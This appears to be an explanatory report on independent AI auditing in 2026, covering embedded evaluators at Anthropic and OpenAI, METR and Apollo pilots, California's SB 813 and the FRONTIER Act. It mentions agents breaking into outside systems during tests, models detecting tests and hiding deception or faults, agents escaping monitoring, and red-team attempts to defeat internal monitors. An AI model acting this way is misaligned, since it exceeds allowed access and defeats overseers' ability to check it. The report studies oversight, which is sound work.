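# Independent verification organisations for AI safety: embedded evaluators, licensed verifiers and auditor registries

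## What an independent AI audit is and who now performs one

In an independent AI audit, people from outside the company that built an AI model check the company's claims about the model's safety, or the company's conduct, against criteria set in advance, and report whether the criteria are met. The companies audited are developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an outside body that a government has designated or licensed as qualified to assess AI risks.

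ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the public has learned about those risks mainly from the developers. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop in October 2024 that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the Princeton technology blog Freedom to Tinker. More openness would only partly solve this. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have good reason to keep many details confidential, and that outsiders often need expert help to interpret the rest. An auditor can study the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can use.

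### Evaluation, audit, compliance and adequacy

If a developer claims that its new model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen, "checking" that claim could mean several different kinds of work.

An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do or tends to do. Here, biologists might grade the model's answers to technical questions, or compare how well novices understand a problem with and without its help. The resulting measurement does not by itself settle whether the developer's claim is true, because the developer may have tested a different version from the one it released, or published only the more reassuring results.

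An auditor starts with a developer's claim and examines the evidence behind it. The auditor finds out which version the developer tested, whether the safety filters were on, who graded the results and what the developer left out, then concludes whether the evidence supports the claim. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to specify those requirements first, or the auditor cannot know what information to collect.

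A compliance audit checks whether a developer has kept its own promises or followed the law. Many of these promises are in frontier AI frameworks, documents on how developers measure and limit catastrophic risk. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies with one by May 2025. A framework might commit the developer to test for biological risk before every release, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a threshold. The auditor would check that the tests took place in time, that somebody compared the score with the threshold, and that any required safeguards were in place at release. A developer could pass the audit with a dangerous model if it had set the threshold too high.

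An adequacy assessment addresses that possibility. It is a judgement on whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it. For the pathogen claim, the assessor would ask whether the threshold is in the right place, whether the tests cover the kinds of help an amateur would need, and whether the safeguards would hold against someone determined to get round them. This takes more judgement than a compliance audit, because the assessor also needs a view on how much risk is acceptable.

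Writers use the term "audit" differently. Homewood and colleagues call a check against a company's voluntary framework a "review" and keep "audit" mostly for legal duties and more formal work, while Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for the whole combination of verifying claims and evaluating practices against standards. Because labels vary, it helps to look at what a report was meant to establish. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, performed an evaluation when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, since it studied the model's effect on AI research and stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

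A reviewer can judge the risk from a model to be low and still think the model may have crossed a threshold in the developer's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI systems speed up the development of more powerful ones. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

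Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors rely on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while at the highest they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible, so even a good audit in 2026 depends partly on trust in the developer.

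### Who counts as independent, and who vouches for the auditor

ISO/IEC's vocabulary classifies checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the developer tests its own model, for instance through its biosecurity staff. In a second-party check, the tester has a user's interest in the model, as a drug company considering buying access would. In a third-party check, the tester is a person or organisation that is independent of the developer and has no user's interest in the model.

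Government is hard to classify. ISO/IEC lists some regulators among its second-party examples, reasoning that they represent consumers, whereas NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US government's standards institute, gives government a separate role. A separate role seems more useful for AI because governments can make rules and compel answers, while private evaluators ordinarily can do neither.

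Who controls an assessor's work matters more than who employs the assessor. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for a company and under its control is still doing first-party work. AI developers hire outsiders for more than one purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes some outside assessors as a supplement to a developer's own staff, who add expertise or capacity during busy periods of testing rather than check its safety claims. If the developer directs that work, the label "third-party" overstates its independence. In one intermediate case, METR drafted the summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation and approved the final text, but Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it in between.

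Several words describe official standing, and they promise different things:

- Registration is entry on a public list. The auditor accepts rules on disclosure and conduct, but nobody has fully tested its competence.
- Designation, or licensing, is a government's decision that a particular body meets set criteria and may do a defined kind of work.
- Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent. ISO/IEC's definition also requires impartiality and consistent operation.
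- Certification concerns the thing under examination. A certifier states that a product, process or company meets specified requirements.

A laboratory might therefore hold accreditation for biological testing without a state licence to assess AI developers, and an auditor could appear on a register with neither. Certificates are also limited in scope. Homewood and colleagues mention that Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for information security. That certificate is relevant to whether a thief could steal the model, but not to whether the model could help the amateur with the pathogen.

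### From the standard to the person who reads the report

An audit is useful only if there is a standard, an auditor who applies it, a body that oversees the auditor, and somebody who uses the report. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain in the NIST primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* that the value of an assessment's result depends on the assessor's competence, consistency and impartiality, and on whether the standard suits the purpose.

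Their example of a bad standard is one for the electrical safety of a coffee pot that covers the cord but ignores the heating element. However carefully an inspector applies it, it can't give confidence that the pot is safe. The equivalent for the pathogen claim would be a standard that covers only whether the model refuses a blunt request, and ignores whether a persistent user can get it to comply. Without a standard, the developer and auditor have to decide what to check in each audit, and nobody can compare one clean report with another.

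An auditor can fail because it lacks expertise or because it depends on the developer. For example, an auditor without biological training may not recognise that a test was too easy, while one that needs the developer's goodwill may recognise this but phrase the finding gently. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

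In American financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation, sets auditing standards, registers and inspects audit firms, and disciplines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Without one, a developer can shop around for a lenient auditor, and a careless auditor risks little more than embarrassment.

The reader of an audit report may be a board, a regulator, an insurer, a customer or the public. The report has no effect unless it reaches someone with the power or motive to act on it. It can also contain too little evidence for readers to check its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers may also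 think an audit gives more assurance than it does, which accountants call the expectations gap. Someone who does not know that the auditor only checked whether the developer had followed its own framework may take "audited" to mean "safe".

Most of this chain is still missing in AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. More than a year later, evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that no standards governed how they work with developers or what their reports must include.

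### The organisations

The field is small, and most of the specialist evaluators are nonprofits.

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies what models can do on long and difficult tasks, and now also reviews risk from inside companies.
- Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people in charge of them.
- Transluce is a research nonprofit that works on understanding and evaluating the behaviour of AI systems.
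- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, evaluates models' biological capabilities, so the pathogen claim would fall to an organisation like this one.
- Redwood Research concentrates on the risk that people lose control of AI systems.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how auditing should be done, and led the writing of *Frontier AI Auditing*.
- The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group; several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions that includes disclosures about access and conflicts of interest.
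- Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads Accenture's work as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.
- The government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they have found problems which developers then fixed.

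An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with nearly the same access as an employee. Most of the specialists on this list are known for evaluating models or studying AI risk, which is somewhat different from auditing a company. Homewood and colleagues also consider accountants, consultants, security auditors and law firms, and for a more ambitious compliance review they suggest pairing one of the Big Four accounting firms with an evaluation firm. The pairing makes sense because accountants have long experience of checking whether a company followed a procedure but would struggle to judge whether a biology test was any good.

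### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

Jefferson Public Radio traces calls for outside testing back most of a decade, and reports that about three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that government should require tests of advanced models. That summer, news broke that AI agents, models that carry out tasks through software with little supervision, had reached real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems from test environments that should have had no access to the open internet. Tom's Guide reports that METR investigated both developers' incidents, working with Redwood on the one at Hugging Face.

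These were failures in the developers' own testing, which made it harder to argue that they could do all the checking themselves. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries supported an international statement calling for independent evaluations. California's governor signed one law on standards for verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. At the White House on 29 September, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

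The four main designs for outside checks differ in who does the checking. In the first, a developer lets evaluators work inside the company on terms the two sides agree between themselves. In the second, a state licenses verification organisations, deciding which bodies are qualified to assess developers. The third puts auditors on a public register and legally requires developers to undergo an audit. In the fourth, government inspectors with legal powers do the checking themselves. The objection to all four is that auditing is premature because the tests it relies on are not yet reliable enough. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

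## Evaluators placed inside laboratories by agreement

The quickest way to get outside evaluators into an AI company is for the company to invite them, since no legislature has to act first. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such agreements in autumn 2026, though with rather different terms on access and publication.

### The case for embedding

Much of the risk arises before a model is released. A developer's staff use new models internally, where a model can do damage if somebody misuses it or it acts against the developer's wishes. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) therefore argued that testing a model just before release does not manage risk adequately. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing, supports this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants outsiders to examine how a company trains its models as well as the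 finished product.

Outsiders also struggle to learn what a model is like by questioning it. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), models can increasingly tell a test from real use and adjust their behaviour. A deceptive model that recognises the test may then give the same answers as a harmless one, and testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs have little hope of telling the two apart. An evaluator inside the company could look at how the developer trained the model, or at records of what it did when nobody was testing it.

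The same goes for the company's conduct. If a developer promises to monitor every AI agent its staff use, a customer cannot check this, but an evaluator with access to the logs can look for agents that escaped monitoring. Amodei writes that embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". His larger proposal, that developers slow down together, depends on such checks. No company will trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can see what the rival is training, so he calls embedding the key step for verifying any such promise.

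He starts with contracts because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is a personal fear rather than a measured forecast, but even someone who doubts it can accept that a contract may start this month, which a law probably won't.

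Amodei also expects good practice to spread without compulsion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is weak evidence by itself because it is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. OpenAI's response to his pledge is a better test.

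### The pilots

METR had tried several forms of access before anyone promised embedding. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR noted that the public version contained much of the evidence Anthropic cited, including evaluation results and the observed behaviour of released models. In March 2026, Anthropic let METR read the unredacted text of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to remove. The same month, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

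Several developers, including Google and Meta, took part in a joint exercise that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and wrote the public report after the participants decided which non-public information it could disclose.

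METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell whether anything was missing.

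The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had less time. According to the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had so much material to read in that time that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### The promises of September 2026

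Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, proposes that every frontier company embed evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to embedding evaluators straight away, whatever its competitors did. The company was under some pressure because one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned that same week, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

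Under the pledge, evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models behave as intended. They would work inside the company permanently, with desks, access badges and company laptops. They would have mostly the same tools and permissions as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, with some exceptions that Anthropic specified later. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

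Altman responded on X the same day, saying that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei considers these steps similar to his own proposal, but they may be weaker in practice. As the Associated Press describes the accord, a company could comply by hiring an auditor who visits occasionally, without giving any outside evaluator a desk or a login.

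### What the evaluators asked for

Six days after Amodei's pledge, researchers and evaluators published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also include people who work for evaluators, such as Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and so have an interest in the terms. They set five conditions:

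1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on what they find.
2. Developers should embed several organisations, with deep expertise in different risks. They should encourage evaluators to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
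3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak promptly and without a filter to the board, and allow them to publish both findings and evidence. The only exception is a time-limited redaction process to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
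4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. This requires some protection from lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can count on even after bad news.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including systems, data, tools, offices and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Developers may make exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

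The signatories want these conditions standardised and enforced, and mention AEF-1 as an early example. They also say that embedding should supplement, not replace, public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

On 14 October, METR made a more technical proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which divides the work into three investigations. In one, METR would analyse misbehaviour by AI inside a developer and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. A developer that trains away every visible fault could end up with a model that has only learned to hide its faults. In another, METR would study whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. The third concerns how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI.

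Evaluators would need more than access to a finished model to answer such questions. For experiments on unreleased models, METR said evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also asked developers to allow private staff interviews and prompt publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

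### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the agency had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in negotiations over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

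Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication afterwards.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.
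- In the top tier, evaluators have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier. METR is so far the only organisation here.

Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This sharing could matter as much as the system access, because an outsider may not know which of a large company's files to open until an employee mentions the right one.

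METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up any veto but can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, information covered by lawyer-client privilege, and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, as long as it does not reveal the material.

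Reuters instead describes the same three categories as things METR may not see at all. In that case METR could unknowingly miss a risk that depends on the architecture, whereas if it has seen the architecture but can't publish it, readers can at least rely on a conclusion that takes it into account. CNA mentions only "certain model architecture details", so the restriction may be narrower than Reuters suggests.

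Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR's evaluators have desks on site and daily contact with staff, but they are there by invitation rather than by law.

Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage. It is working on an agreement with Faculty that would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic is also in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

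### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The agreements focus on models during training and internal use, where the case for embedding is strongest. OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, according to its announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training.

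Apollo's part is the closest to a usual audit because it starts from claims. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models might covertly work against the company. They will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of behaviour that its monitors flagged, and conversations with researchers. It can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may talk to.

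Apollo will publish two reports, which will include its methods and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it, such as that a monitor was off for a week, only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish testimony that no written record supports.

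METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR outlined in its October proposal. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

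Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, will embed researchers to monitor training runs and help fix problems. Its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He seems right, and if OpenAI directs the work, it would count as first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent assurance.

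### How the agreements compare with the promise

| | What Amodei promised | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Permanent, with desks, badges and laptops | Six staff with office space and company hardware | Six Apollo staff for four months; Goodfire researchers also embedded |
| Access to systems | Mostly the same as internal risk-assessment teams | Roughly the same as those teams, with exceptions for customer data, privileged information and architecture | Some of the resources that researchers use, depending on the assessment |
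| Access to staff | Implied by "employee-like" | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects or approves the staff for Apollo and Transluce |
| Publication | No editorial control by the company | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question in public | Apollo publishes two reports and can explain the effect of redactions; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

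Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to fulfilling the promise. It falls short of the Evaluator Forum's conditions in one respect, because it lets Anthropic withhold the design of its model. The conditions would let a company withhold data belonging to customers and other third parties, but not its own model's design. METR is also the only evaluator covered so far, and it mostly studies the loss of control over AI. SecureBio, which covers biological risk, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

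OpenAI's first phase does not provide employee-like access, because Apollo has to put its questions to people OpenAI selects, whereas an employee can ordinarily approach colleagues directly. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the programme and calls the partners credible. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may be building up to what Altman promised. The programme also meets one of the Forum's conditions rather well, by bringing in four organisations with different methods.

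Google, Meta and xAI have taken smaller steps, none of which puts an evaluator inside the company. All three signed the accord, and the Evaluator Forum's signatories cite posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI among the industry's calls for embedding. Google and Meta shared internal models with METR for the joint exercise in early 2026, and METR says xAI has provided it with access and free use of models.

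### The company sets the terms

Critics object to companies setting the terms of their own evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts told Reuters that this casts doubt on the reviewers' independence. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors study, or let it set different terms for each of them. It adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams.

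A developer that dislikes a report can also let the agreement lapse and invite a less critical evaluator, because only the agreement entitles an evaluator to be in the building. It may never have to do so, because an evaluator who hopes to return already has a reason to soften criticism. The Forum's condition on retaliation is meant to prevent this, but protection from lawsuits and secure funding do not oblige a company to renew the agreement.

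Voluntary checks could also crowd out compulsory ones. Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would stop American states from requiring independent evaluations. Anthropic has also published a framework for federal rules that would require the most advanced developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not choose a lenient one. The two positions are consistent if a federal requirement replaces the state ones. But if Congress passed only the restriction on states, Americans would depend largely on what each company chose to allow.

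Defenders of embedding can point out that evaluators have criticised their hosts without losing access. In May 2026 METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that its models posed little risk through automated research. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. METR also accepts no payment for this work, so an offended developer can take away its access but not its income. This example is encouraging, but it involves one developer that has staked its reputation on safety, and it offers little evidence of how a less willing company would react.

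Publicity gives evaluators some further protection. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, but by November Apollo had the right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions and to report that OpenAI had refused an attestation. Because Altman had publicly promised employee-like access, researchers were pointing out the shortfall within a day of OpenAI's announcement. Publicity can't replace the missing evidence, though. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz complained about this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

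The main proponents do not defend contracts as a permanent solution. Amodei asked governments in September to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he listed embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. For now, agreements give outsiders access they would not otherwise have, and lawmakers can learn from them which terms are workable. However, they cannot bind a developer that refuses to sign one.

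## Verification organisations licensed by the state

Developers who arrange their own checks decide who is qualified to carry them out. Under licensing, the state makes that decision, and it can also require developers to hire a licensed body. Under California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), but developers do not have to hire one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire an IVO.

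### Regulatory markets

The idea behind both texts comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argue that legislators lack the specialist knowledge to turn the public's wishes into technical rules, and that companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They propose that the government decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators that can achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulators would compete for customers by finding better or cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcome.

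Suppose the government requires that no model give an amateur serious help in making a pathogen. One regulator might have biologists grade each model's answers before release. Another might monitor how customers use the model for suspicious patterns. If monitoring worked just as well and cost less, companies would move to the second regulator without the legislature having to amend the law.

Supporters think this arrangement can keep up with AI better than an agency could. A test written into a statute stays there until legislators vote again, and an American agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments before changing a rule. A private verifier could replace a test within days of learning that models can cheat on it. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy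 group, argued for the bill on these grounds. The group warned that technical requirements in a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likewise praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law.

The other claimed advantage is in hiring. People who can evaluate a frontier model can usually find well-paid work at a developer. A government agency has to hire them on public-sector pay scales, while a private verifier can charge fees and pay market salaries. This seems right, but a verifier still has to outbid the developers, and most of today's specialist evaluators are nonprofits.

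The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Ball's proposal needs this incentive because developers could opt out, which Hadfield and Clark's would not allow.

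Fathom, a nonprofit that says it developed and championed the independent verification model, has taken these ideas to legislatures and sponsored SB 813. It says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. Fathom's IVOs have a smaller role than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, because they assess developers and may recommend changes but do not write binding rules.

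### California's designation scheme

SB 813 was initially close to Ball's proposal. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer qualified. A certificate would have helped the developer in court.

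By June 2026 the bill had become a plan for a seven-member state commission. The commission would have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for developers that wanted to show they far exceeded it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity. TechNet, a trade association, complained that Ohio and Connecticut were working on different schemes and that companies could face conflicting ideas of best practice.

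Legislators then dropped the commission and its standards. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7. It approved the final one by 37 to 0, probably in part because the most contested parts were gone.

The law as signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes California's Government Operations Agency responsible for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). It defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The auditor can be a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation.

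An applicant must submit its qualifications, evidence that it meets the agency's criteria, and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, with documents that let the agency verify all this. The agency writes the criteria, but it must at least consider whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and explain the basis for its assessment
- employs or engages people with enough technical expertise
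- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it.

The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The last category is broad enough to cover a verifier that passes everyone. However, the law does not require the agency to repeat or inspect any IVO's work, so the agency may have to rely on complaints or press reports to find such a verifier.

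Working groups will advise on standards, procedures and criteria. Their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how developers build and test models, but they will also help decide who is fit to assess their employers. Drawing them from rival companies may stop a single developer from shaping the criteria to suit itself, but it does less to stop the companies from agreeing on lenient criteria.

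Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and describes changes to the information in its application and to any governance or funding arrangements that could affect its independence. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes and justifies the redactions. The law does not require the reports to include what an IVO found at any developer.

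The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements, criteria and procedures. This deadline does not apply to the first designation. If the agency uses all of its time, the first annual reports will not arrive before 2029.

This scheme omits most of Hadfield and Clark's market. California sets no outcome for IVOs to achieve, and the law states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI. It also gives an IVO no right to enter a developer's offices or see its records, so a designated IVO would depend on a contract for access, as METR does at Anthropic.

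Developers may still have reasons to hire a licensed verifier. A hospital that buys AI software might insist on an assessment. A developer might also want evidence for a future lawsuit, since an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant in court, though not conclusive. SB 813 may matter most as a foundation for later laws. The Assembly committee's analysis pointed out that several Californian bills had tried to require AI audits, and none had succeeded. It suggested that the main obstacle was the absence of a framework, rather than a lack of interest. Such a framework would set out who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent and accountable. Once California has a list of bodies it considers competent, legislators could require developers to use them.

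### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, includes the obligation that California left out. It sorts developers by their use of computing power, their revenue and their spending on AI. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include the developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties | Outside check |
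|---|---|---|---|
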